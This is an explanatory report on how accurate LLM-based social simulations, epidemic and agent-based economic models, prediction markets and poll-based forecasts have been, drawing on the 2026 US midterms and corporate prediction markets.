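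Tests of single respondents can't show what happens when agents react to one another. A simulation is supposed to find steps in those interactions that nobody would guess, but small errors can also grow there. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other player gets none.

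The researchers told agents to play strategically for the highest score over ten rounds. They gave the same description as a paragraph, a list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing only the format moved the cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by as much as 76 percentage points, but moved another model's rate by one point.

Someone who had used only one format might have published a theory of why strategic people cooperate. Similarly, a price war in the toaster simulation could break out when the operators describe the rival's chief executive in a table but not when they use a paragraph. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network, and the polarisation they measured depended on how strongly the network linked similar agents and on which agents held the best-connected positions.

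They warn that an overall pattern can look stable while the process beneath it is not. For example, two runs might both end with separate political camps, but with many of the agents in different camps each time. They want researchers to vary details such as formatting before making claims, with the strictest checks for claims about policy. This is a sensible minimum because it can detect mechanisms that depend on formatting, but it can't detect one that is consistently wrong. The rival simulation, for instance, might blame the rival in every format.

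In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) varied the rules of trade instead. Four simulated buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Total gains are highest when the three highest-value buyers trade with the three lowest-cost sellers, which yields (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65), or 120. The same agents, with the same values and costs, traded under five sets of rules. The table shows the percentage of possible gains they achieved under each.

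| Rules of trade | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids and asks, matched by a program | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Open order book | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Random pairs bargain | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
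| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | |

Changing the rules moved the average by 32 points, and changing the model moved it by 24. The effect of the rules also depended on the model. Gemini did best of all when a program matched the bids and worst of all with an open order book, so a study that used only one set of rules would have given a misleading impression of it.

Real markets also depend on their rules, so a simulation's dependence on them isn't a fault in itself. But it means the operators must get the rules right and shouldn't attribute results that come from the matching program to the agents' psychology.

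The results with posted prices are more worrying for a firm that wants to simulate shops. At a competitive price, between 65 and 70, buyers would get roughly half of the gains. When simulated sellers posted prices, they set them so low that buyers got 83.7%. When simulated buyers posted prices, they set them so high that they kept only 14.3%. A rival shop simulated this way would undercut the firm far too readily.

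Chupilkin had no human traders for comparison, but *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with humans. It repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith in which buyers and sellers trade through an open order book, each knowing only their own price limit. In the decades since Smith's experiment, researchers have repeatedly found that prices among human traders settle over several rounds close to the level at which supply equals demand.

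In the new version, 11 simulated buyers and 11 sellers traded for five rounds, and the competitive price was $2. The table shows how far prices typically were from $2, as a percentage of $2.

| Traders | Round 1 | Round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 11.8% | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

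After five rounds, the best simulated market performed about as well as people had at the start. The full-sized GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, partly because its agents kept improving their offers a cent at a time without agreeing to a trade. Struski and colleagues didn't design the experiment to compare model sizes, so this isn't good evidence that smaller models are better stand-ins for people.

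This also affects how researchers interpret other simulations. Economists usually take prices that stay above the competitive level as a sign of collusion. If language-model traders often fail to reach that level even when they aren't colluding, high prices in a simulated market may come from poor bargaining. In that case, a regulator who used the simulation to write rules against collusion would be addressing the wrong cause.

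### Epidemic models with a record

Language-model simulations of this kind are too new to have long forecasting records. Epidemiologists have used mechanistic models for much longer, and during COVID-19 they published projections in advance. If a mechanism improves forecasts, the benefit should be visible in the accuracy of those projections.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams of modellers to project what would happen over the next three to twelve months under stated conditions. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less contagious variant. Four to nine teams took part in each round, and the Hub combined their projections.

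Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored 14 rounds using the weighted interval score, which grades forecasts given as ranges. The score adds penalties for wide ranges and for results that fall outside them, so lower is better, as with the Brier score. The evaluation concentrated on the scenarios and weeks that had turned out closest to reality, to avoid penalizing the models for wrong assumptions about the world.

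The combined projections scored 46% better than a no-change baseline for cases, 39% better for hospital admissions and 58% better for deaths. They scored 41% to 104% worse than forecasts that other modellers made four weeks ahead, but those forecasters usually had much newer data. Neither comparison measures how much modelling a causal mechanism improves a projection. Measuring that would require a purely statistical forecast made at the same time, with the same information, for the same weeks.

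The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until a new variant arrived that they had not included. The models were also poor at predicting turning points. They correctly identified whether numbers were rising, falling or flat 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and identified only 24% of the increases, which are when hospitals most need a warning.

Howerton and colleagues also checked whether the most realistic scenarios had produced the best projections, as they should if the models had the right mechanisms. This happened in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections based on less realistic assumptions did better, which suggests that the models were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Projections could also fail when an assumption was realistic. In the summer of 2021, the scenarios covered the true contagiousness of the Delta variant, but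 the projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Vaccine protection had faded faster than expected, and people had changed their behaviour.

American officials used these projections to help decide who should get booster shots. The important figure for that decision is the difference between the scenarios with and without boosters, but the evaluation did not score that difference.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) compared models with human judgement more directly in a smaller study, *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. They collected forecasts from 32 researchers and volunteers over 21 weeks, though usually only about six people answered a given question. They also built two models. The renewal model estimated how many people each infected person would infect and carried that rate forward. The convolution model predicted deaths from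 earlier reported cases, using the usual delay and the share of patients who die.

The table gives scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, relative to a combination of other teams' models.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Other teams' models, combined | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People's forecasts, combined | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | – | 1.22 |

People predicted cases, which depend on behaviour and policy, better than the combined models did. They may have known about the partial lockdown that Germany announced in November 2020, and they adapted fastest when cases stopped rising. The combined models did better on deaths, where many of those two weeks ahead will come from infections that have already occurred. People were also badly overconfident, as the ranges that should have contained 90% of case numbers contained 55%.

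Bosse and colleagues built a renewal model that forecast deaths from past deaths alone, and a convolution model that added the link from cases to deaths, which cut the error by about a third. This link is well understood and the delay is easy to measure. The advantage shrank three and four weeks ahead, because the convolution model then depended more on forecasts of cases. A statistical model that used past cases without any theory of disease might have gained as much, so even this result shows only that the right earlier measurement helps, and that the modellers knew which one to use because they understood the mechanism.

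According to the study, forecasts can mislead people who use them to choose policies. Someone who predicts that cases will fall may be assuming that the government will act. If so, a government that decides not to act because of the forecast is relying on a prediction that assumed it would. A mechanistic model can deliberately leave the policy out, which people find hard to do in their heads.

### Simulated economies against simple rules

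Agent-based models of whole economies have had similar tests. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulated Austria with one agent for every person and business. Firms hire, produce, borrow and sometimes go bankrupt, and a bankruptcy can reduce the income of the firm's suppliers and workers. The researchers set the model to match the economy in each of 39 quarters, ran it 500 times from each starting point, and compared the average of those runs with what happened between 2010 and 2019.

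They tested it against several alternatives. The simplest, AR(1), forecasts growth only from its own recent value and long-run average. A VAR forecasts several economic series from one another, and a VECM adds long-run relationships between them. A DSGE model, the kind central banks commonly use, assumes that households and firms plan ahead rationally. The table shows the results converted into the typical error in the level of GDP.

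| Forecast | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| VECM | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| AR(1) | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Agent-based model | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| DSGE | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| VAR | 1.8% | 5.8% |

The agent-based model simulates millions of Austrians, but its GDP forecasts did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of the VAR or AR(1), which is a one-line equation. Matching these standard models was still an achievement, because agent-based models had rarely been able to forecast at all. The accuracy may be similar partly because the simulated firms use AR(1) rules to form the expectations that drive production. The test also used revised economic data that real forecasters wouldn't have had at the time.

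*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) reports three-year forecasts for 38 countries from a model whose seven most influential settings had been tuned. In 33 countries, the model had lower errors than both AR(1) and the earlier agent-based model from Poledna's institute on every measure considered. Tuning evidently improves forecasts, but it is less clear whether it also corrects the mechanism, since five of the seven settings affect how much firms plan to produce, and different combinations of values might fit equally well.

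For comparison, the International Monetary Fund's year-ahead forecasts of growth in advanced economies are off by about 1.3 percentage points, according to *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026). Austria's economy was also fairly stable in the 2010s. When an economy changes little, a model with a detailed mechanism has few chances to outperform a rule that extends the recent past.

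The lockdowns of 2020 were a better test, because no recent data resembled them. In *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model*, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) describe a forecast for Britain they published on May 21, 2020. Their model has one firm for each of 55 industries and a single household, so it tracks flows between industries instead of individual people. In the model, restaurants that close order less food. Factories can draw on warehouse stocks for a while, and when an input runs out, they stop only if industry analysts had told the researchers it was essential.

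Under the reopening plan closest to what the government did, the model forecast that second-quarter GDP would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The official estimate of the actual fall was 22.1%. The Bank of England had forecast a fall of roughly 30%, and the median of other forecasts, on the same basis, was about 18%.

This was one forecast of one event, and its accuracy could be partly luck. The results for separate industries help show how much, because they are intermediate measurements like those that would distinguish the two toaster simulations. The average error for an industry was 13.5%, far larger than the error in the total, so many of the industry errors must have cancelled out. The model did particularly badly on car making and air transport. In a slightly revised version, though, the correlation between predicted and actual falls was 0.75, so the model predicted fairly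 well where the damage would be.

Pichler and colleagues could also change the model to see which steps mattered. The results depended heavily on assumptions about which inputs firms could do without and how much stock they held. Both assumptions came from surveys, which is better support than most social simulations have for theirs.

The model also produced the surprising result that reopening only a few industries can reduce total output, because the reopened firms compete for scarce supplies from industries that are still closed. The success of the main forecast is a reason to take this result seriously, but it didn't test whether a partial reopening has this effect.

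## Which has been more accurate on elections and other public events

One accurate lockdown forecast could be luck. Elections are a better test because hundreds of races finish on the same night and the results are public. Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, traders priced nearly every race for Congress, and at least two research teams made forecasts with simulated voters. The traders did about as well as good poll-based forecasts. In the more careful of the two simulation tests, the simulated voters did worse than the polls.

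### Prices before the midterms

*Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026) gives the odds on both big exchanges two days before the vote. *Nate Silver Reveals ‘Insane’ Pattern in Final Election Forecasts* (Forster, 2026) gives the final figures from Silver's poll-based model.

| Chance that Democrats win | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, November 1 | 69% | 92% |
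| Polymarket, November 1 | 72% | 94% |
| Silver's model, November 3 | 80% | Almost certain |

On the evening before the vote, both exchanges put the odds of Democrats winning both chambers at about 3 to 1 (Chinn, *Prediction Markets on the Congressional Balance of Power Odds*, 2026). Democrats won both. The final Senate count was 56–44, after Mary Peltola won Alaska (The National, *US midterms 2026*, 2026).

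Because the Democrats won, the most confident forecast gets the best score. The Brier scores for the Senate are about 0.10 for Kalshi, 0.08 for Polymarket and 0.04 for Silver. One result is hardly any evidence that Silver's 80% was a better estimate than Kalshi's 69%.

Individual races provide more evidence, though it is still limited. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, announced that favourites on prediction markets had won 479 of the first 487 races, or 98% (Boniello, 2026, *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*). But most American races have an obvious winner months in advance, so almost any sensible forecaster would do about as well. Silver replied that traders had learned from polls and models which way the election was going, and that the better models had produced more confident forecasts sooner.

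*Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compares Polymarket's prices with Silver's model in 415 House districts, using forecasts from the day before the vote. In 289 districts, their squared errors differed by less than 0.001. Over all 415, Polymarket was more accurate on average, with a Brier score of 0.0249 compared with the model's 0.0285. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in eight. McClure's calculation probably overstates the evidence, because it treats districts as unrelated, and they tend to move together in a wave election.

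The Senate had fewer safe seats. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scores both groups on 16 races, again using forecasts from the day before. The superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' forecasts, but it gives enough detail for readers to see where the difference came from.

| Democrat's chance of winning | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' advantage in squared error |
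|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

The superforecasters' whole lead came from these five races, and over the other 11 they and the traders were about even. The Democrat won all five, and the superforecasters had rated the Democrat's chances higher than traders did each time. So a single correct hunch, that Democrats would do a little better than traders expected, could have produced the result. A loss for the Democrat in Iowa alone would have erased about three-quarters of the lead.

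Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the whole campaign, which says that markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the race. Markets did better as election day approached and the polls and forecasts became stale. Traders can use information that arrives too late for a pollster. Silver suggested, for example, that traders in Nevada were already pricing in data on early voting. This late improvement is useful to someone covering the election on television, but not to a firm that had to place its orders in September.

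### Favourites that lost

The traders' worst miss of the night was in South Carolina's Senate race. On the afternoon of election day, prices on both exchanges implied a 70% chance that the Republican, Darline Graham, would win, according to Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026). The Democrat, Annie Andrews, beat her in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

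Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on bigger upsets earlier in the year in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, where candidates with odds as high as 90% lost. On the morning of Brazil's runoff, traders gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance, but Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won with 51.8% of the vote. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, traders gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance, but David Crowley won.

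Kalshi's founders defended the Wisconsin price, and one of them, Luana Lopes Lara, wrote that "5% is not 0%" (Fortune, 2026). This is true, but an exchange whose 95% favourites lost half the time could offer the same defence. Reporters write about the favourites that lose and ignore the rest, so a list of upsets can't show whether such favourites lost 5% or 15% of the time.

Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, counted how often favourites won across all 2026 primaries with a market on Kalshi or Polymarket. Candidates priced at 75% won about 75% of the time. The main flaw was a small long-shot bias, meaning that unlikely candidates won less often than their prices implied.

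The economists Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found a much larger bias in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts on all kinds of subjects. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that rate, a contract that costs 5 cents pays out about 2% of the time. Someone using Kalshi to judge a remote risk should therefore assume the true chance is lower than the price implies, at least until enough traders learn to exploit the bias.

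This may partly explain why the exchanges gave Republicans a 6–8% chance of keeping the House when Silver's model gave them almost none. It also weakens the founders' defence of the Wisconsin price, because based on Kalshi's record, a 5% long shot should win less than one time in 20.

Calibration is more informative than the percentage of markets that were right, because that percentage depends heavily on the questions. An exchange that lists only toss-ups should be right about half the time, however good its prices are. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined 2,500 markets from the 2024 election, with $2.5 billion in trades. They counted Polymarket as right in 67%, the lowest share of the exchanges they compared, DL News reports. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy* showed in June 2026 that the two exchanges had picked the winner in 85.9% of the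 elections they both covered. Mansour's figure was 98%. The gap between 67% and 98% doesn't show that markets improved in two years, because the questions may have differed in difficulty.

Clinton and Huang's ranking has the same weakness wherever the exchanges listed different contracts. It is still some evidence against the idea that more money makes prices more accurate, because Polymarket was by far the largest exchange in that election and did not rank first.

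### Markets on inflation and foreign affairs

Market prices on elections can be compared with plenty of polls, but on other subjects the natural comparison is with experts' forecasts. Federal Reserve economists compared Kalshi's contracts on economic statistics with the consensus of professional forecasters. Kalshi's prices were more accurate for overall inflation and about as accurate for unemployment and for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. Traders could look up the professionals' forecasts before betting, so they could easily match them, but they had to do more than copy them to be more accurate on overall inflation.

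An older experiment gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers chose at random who would trade. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports this experiment, which was part of the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that Good Judgment grew out of. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events. Some traded in a market that ranked them by their earnings, and others stated probabilities, alone or in teams.

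The market beat the plain average of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the average further from 50%. So trading wasn't essential. A market does some of this weighting automatically, by giving successful traders more money to bet with, but a good statistician can do it at least as well. However, the participants weren't trading for real profits, and a market with large prizes might attract better-informed people.

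### Simulated voters in 14 Senate races

Simulated respondents have a much shorter public record. Most tests of simulated voters use past elections, whose results may be in the language model's training data. The survey company Verasight avoided this problem in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* by simulating voters in 14 competitive Senate races and finalizing its forecasts five weeks before the election.

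The team began with a table of 21 million population groups, each with its own combination of traits. They adjusted the table to match the results of the 2024 election and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures for how many Americans identify with each party. They drew 1,000 simulated people per state from the table and used GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, to estimate how likely each was to vote for each candidate. They compared the resulting estimates with polling averages from the same day.

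| Forecast | Typical error in the margin | Average lean | Correct winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters | 8.3 points | 5.7 points too Republican | 9 of 14 |
| Polling averages | 6.4 points | 3.8 points too Republican | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. It includes both a lean shared by all the races and scatter from one race to the next. Subtracting the squared lean from the squared typical error and taking the square root gives a scatter of 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls. About two-thirds of the gap in squared error therefore comes from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. Adjusting the population to match 2024, a good year for Republicans, may have contributed to that lean.

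Another simulation leaned the other way, so no single correction would fix both. In *Polling Without People*, published in a journal of the American Political Science Association, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated voters in the House elections. They gave their simulated people biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news, and took them through the mental steps of answering a survey. The simulation gave Democrats a national lead of 18.7 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

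Democrats did win the House, as every other serious forecast also predicted. Even if national polls underestimated Democrats by 3.8 points, as the Senate polls did in Verasight's test, the real lead would have been 12.5 points and the simulation would still have been six points too high. A simpler version, which described people only by their demographics, had produced a smaller Democratic lead than the polls. Adding detail raised the lead to ten points above the polls. Jonaitis and colleagues list left-leaning bias as a continuing problem.

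Simulated polls could still be useful if they showed how different groups would vote. When Verasight compared its simulated groups with CNN's survey of voters, the differences between groups were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but too small. The Pew report discussed earlier found, by contrast, that simulated people exaggerate differences between groups. The two studies may disagree because Verasight asked for probabilities. A simulated voter who is 70% likely to choose a Democrat counts as 0.7 of a vote, whereas one who has to pick will nearly always pick the Democrat.

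The largest errors were among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. A campaign would probably most want help with these voters, since their party and past votes are poor predictors of what they will do next.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, and G. Elliott Morris, who co-wrote the report, builds poll-based election models, so both have an interest in human polls winning. Fixing the forecasts in advance reduced the opportunity to tilt the result, but a company that specializes in simulations might have built a better one. With only 14 races, one fewer correct winner is also very little evidence. Verasight's earlier work makes the evidence stronger. In 2025, simulated answers about Trump's approval and the vote for Congress missed the real figures by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model (FlowingData, 2025). The older GPT-4o mini did best in that test, and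 Verasight notes that the newer o3 and GPT-5 did worse.

Aaru also simulated voters in the 2024 presidential election, and the results wrongly pointed to a win for Kamala Harris. Silver's final polling average also had Harris ahead, by one point, so many pollsters made the same mistake. It was more embarrassing for Aaru because Silver Bulletin quotes its cofounder, Cameron Fink, as saying that no traditional polls would exist by the next general election. Traditional polls still existed in 2026, and they were more accurate in Verasight's test.

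### Turning a lead into a probability

Verasight's simulation predicts a margin, and a market price is a probability, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. Axios' *New Jersey governor's race* (2025) gives an example with only 100 voters, all honest and certain to vote, of whom 51 tell a pollster they support candidate A. The poll shows a two-point lead, but a market should give A a nearly 100% chance of winning. Real polls are much less certain. In the summer of 2026, a poll of Maine's Senate race had the Democrat ahead by 49% to 46% and Polymarket traders gave the Democrats a 68% chance of winning (Tufts Now, 2026), and both figures could be right.

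Converting a margin into a probability requires an estimate of how wrong the margin might be. For example, in late September Solid Purple's *South Carolina Senate Race*, a page from a forecasting website, forecast a Graham win by 6.8 points. In 80% of its simulations, which were statistical and had no simulated people, the result fell between Graham winning by 14.8 points and Andrews winning by 1.2, a range of 8 points on either side of the forecast.

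If the possible results follow a bell curve, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so one standard deviation is 8/1.28, or about 6.2 points. A tie is 6.8 points from the middle, or 1.09 standard deviations. That puts 86% of the curve on Graham's side of a tie, which matches the 86% chance the website gave her.

The same steps work for simulated voters. If Verasight's method had shown Graham ahead by 6.8 points, its typical error of 8.3 points would imply a 79% chance of a Graham win. Andrews won, so that forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.63. Polymarket, which gave Graham 74% on the day before the election, would score 0.55. This example uses a made-up lead, an error that nobody knew until after the election, and forecasts from different dates. A fair test would compare forecasts made on the same day in many races, and estimate the simulation's typical error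 from earlier elections.

Going from a price to a margin is harder because the price alone doesn't show how far off traders thought the forecast could typically be. If they assumed 6.2 points, a 74% chance implies that they expected Graham to win by about 4. The same price would imply a lead of 2.6 if they assumed only 4 points.

Some exchanges avoid the conversion by letting people bet on the margin of victory. Next Event Horizon's *How Kalshi And Polymarket Did On Election Day* calls the 2025 results mixed. Kalshi traders thought Zohran Mamdani would most likely win the New York mayoral race by more than 24 points, but his actual lead looked likely to be in the high single digits. Polymarket traders favoured a lead of 10 to 20 points. These markets would be the easiest way to compare traders with simulated voters, since both would be forecasting the margin.

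The midterm scorecards compared markets with models and superforecasters, or simulated voters with polls, but never markets with simulated voters, so the best available comparison is indirect. Five weeks before the election, Verasight's simulated voters were less accurate than polling averages. According to the New York Times, markets were about as accurate as poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign. Markets were therefore probably more accurate than simulated voters at that point, particularly because good forecasting models correct some of the faults in raw polling averages, though the difference may not have been large.

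### What both owe to the polls

Market prices and poll-based forecasts were so similar in 2026 partly because traders read polls. Silver noted that Polymarket and his model differed by only three points in the average state. The political scientist Alan Abramowitz told Croucher that he ignores prediction markets, which he thinks mostly follow polls and pundits. The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks prices reflect how bettors interpret the polls, combined with clues such as early voting.

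Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien studied betting on presidential elections back to 1880. Croucher reports that they found that once scientific polling existed, prices on the eve of an election added nothing to what polls could predict. When the polls were badly wrong in 1948, so were the bettors, who made Thomas Dewey almost a 9-to-1 favourite over Harry Truman. Wlezien points out that this research predates Kalshi and Polymarket, which have far more money and might do better.

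The times when traders disagreed with the polls show what traders add. Prediction markets owe their reputation to the 2024 presidential election, when polls showed a toss-up and Polymarket gave Trump a roughly 60% chance on the morning of the vote. His win was very weak evidence that the markets were more accurate, because it favours a 60% forecast over a 50% forecast by odds of only 6 to 5. Even so, a supporter of the markets quoted in Hochstein (2024) said the result proved they were a better source of information than polls. Morris says in an explanation of his FiftyPlusOne model that his earlier poll-based model beat all the prediction markets in outside tests on the same year's congressional races.

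The March 2026 Texas Democratic Senate primary is better evidence of traders' accuracy. *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race* (Lovinger, 2026) reports that Jasmine Crockett led the polling average for nearly the whole campaign, yet traders put her chances below 40% for much of it. James Talarico won. Polls of primaries are often poor because it is hard to predict who will vote and voters can't fall back on party loyalty. The kind of local knowledge Hayek described might well matter more in primaries.

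In November, Polymarket traders were closer to the result than Silver's model in some states and further from it in others. They were more sceptical of Democrats than the model in Iowa and Kansas, where polls had gone wrong before, and the Democrats won both. They were more optimistic than the model about Peltola in Alaska, and she won. In South Carolina, three of the four polls that Solid Purple listed from August and September had the candidates within two points of each other. Traders who still made Graham a 70% favourite on election day may have been relying on the state's Republican history. Correcting polls for their past mistakes is sensible on average, but it makes forecasts worse when pollsters have already fixed the problem or the error changes direction.

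Simulated voters depend on polls in less obvious ways. Verasight took its figures for party identification from Pew, which gets them by surveying people. Language models also learn from news stories that report poll results. If those stories say that young people are turning against the president, a simulated voter may reproduce what real young people told a pollster last month. The simulation can then look accurate even if it can't detect a change that no pollster has measured yet.

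Simulated voters could add answers to questions nobody has asked real people, such as how independents would respond to a particular advertisement. Accuracy on elections is poor evidence that they can do this. Verasight calls elections "arguably a best-case scenario" for simulated respondents, because models have so much information about how Americans vote.

A market can give people a reason to collect new information. In 2024, a French trader known as Théo won tens of millions of dollars by betting on Trump. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had commissioned his own surveys, which asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, because he thought some Trump supporters wouldn't admit their own preference. His bets moved the price, but he kept the survey results private.

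## What decision-makers have done with markets and simulations

Théo's surveys helped him decide how much to bet on Trump. Most people who consult a forecast are deciding something other than how much to bet, and a more accurate forecast helps them only if it could change their choice. If the appliance managers would arrange a loan whenever the risk of falling sales is above 30%, they gain nothing by learning that the risk is 70% rather than 62%.

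### Betting on the company's own plans

Siemens had employees bet on project deadlines as early as the 1990s, and dozens of large firms have since run their own markets. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analyses trades from three of these firms. Google's 1,465 traders bet mostly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Traders at Ford bet on weekly sales of six vehicle lines and on how focus groups would react to new features. At Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials, 57 chosen employees bet on prices and economic statistics that affect its business. Traders could win small prizes, except at Koch, where the only reward was recognition.

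Ford provides the best test of accuracy because it employs experts to forecast weekly sales and uses their forecasts to plan purchases and production. Google and Koch had no such forecasts, so the researchers used a substitute. Someone knowledgeable had either divided the possible results into equally likely ranges or set a threshold that the result should exceed half the time. The researchers treated the middle of those ranges, or the threshold, as a forecast.

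| Market | Competing forecast | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | Official expert forecast | 26% | 14% |
| Google, demand for its products | Middle of the expert's ranges | 27% | 15% |
| Koch, economic figures | Middle of the expert's ranges | 8% | 4% |
| Koch, economic figures | Expert's threshold | 9% | 5% |

Ford could hold 14% less spare stock if it keeps that stock in proportion to its typical forecasting error. However, the comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten if traders and experts were equally good. The gaps at Google and Koch are very unlikely to be luck, but the people who drew up the ranges there may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecasters. Cowgill also helped create Google's markets before he became an economist.

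Google's traders were too optimistic about whether their colleagues would meet deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that when the price implied a 50% chance that a project would finish on time, the true chance was about 25%. People working on a project, their friends and new employees tended to bet on the optimistic side. Traders' moods also affected prices, which were typically three or four points higher for good outcomes the day after Google's shares rose by 2%. More experienced traders bet against the optimism, and it had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data. A firm that opens a market this month to decide whether to delay a launch next month would get optimistic prices before traders had time to correct them.

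### What Google and Ford did with the prices

Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire someone to lead an important new team, and traders in a prediction market had rated its chances very low. A senior executive discussed the missed goal at a company meeting and joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Managers changed the plans for the team and the kind of candidate they wanted, and filled the post that quarter. The market may have prompted these changes, though six failures might have been enough without it.

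Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to test whether prediction markets help a company meet its goals. They wanted to choose at random which of Google's goals would have a market, but gave up the idea after calculating that Google had too few goals for them to detect any plausible effect.

Ford used its feature markets to get more information from focus groups, which are small and expensive. It combined the market's forecast of how a group would respond with the group's actual response. In 2011 the company said that trading had led it to leave a bike carrier and a built-in vacuum cleaner out of future models.

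These were the least accurate markets in the study. Ford eventually showed every feature to a group and never refunded a bet, so selection bias doesn't explain why features with low or middling prices did so badly. Traders overrated most features but presumably rated the vacuum cleaner poorly, which makes the decision about it look fairly safe, though nobody can check because Ford never sold it.

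### Why firms closed their markets

According to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), another economist praised the study as evidence that corporate markets work well, and Hanson replied that it depends on what "worked" means, because the companies had discontinued the markets. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz were not free to name, became a well-known debacle.

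They suggest several reasons why managers might do this. A low price puts on record that a project was in trouble before it failed, and a chief executive may prefer vaguer measures of performance. Managers may already know about the problem and not want the whole staff to know. Employees who are too optimistic may work harder. If a market reveals that a major project is about to fail, the company may have to tell its shareholders or stop its employees from trading its shares. Google avoided this by running no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

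Some of these reasons are better than others, but they all apply most strongly to the most useful forecasts. If the appliance firm's market put the chance of a failed toaster launch at 80%, the managers who most needed to act on the forecast would also have the most to lose if others saw it.

### Public prices and private decisions

Public markets don't depend on a chief executive's approval, but Asterisk's review found little sign that decision-makers use them, except to monitor risks such as wars. The author began with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and judged that 6,797 could be useful if they were accurate and reached the right people. During the 2026 war with Iran, energy traders and shipping companies could use market prices on how the conflict would develop. The author also thought markets on tariffs produced useful information.

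The review describes one personal decision in full. In February 2020 its author saw COVID-19 forecasts on Metaculus, cancelled a trip and avoided being stranded. Forecasters on Metaculus did not bet money. In 2021 Kalshi offered weekly markets on case numbers and vaccination, which attracted an average of only $8,000 each. Shortly before the Omicron variant arrived, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain level, and cases soon exceeded it. No hospital system or health agency seems to have adopted the forecasts.

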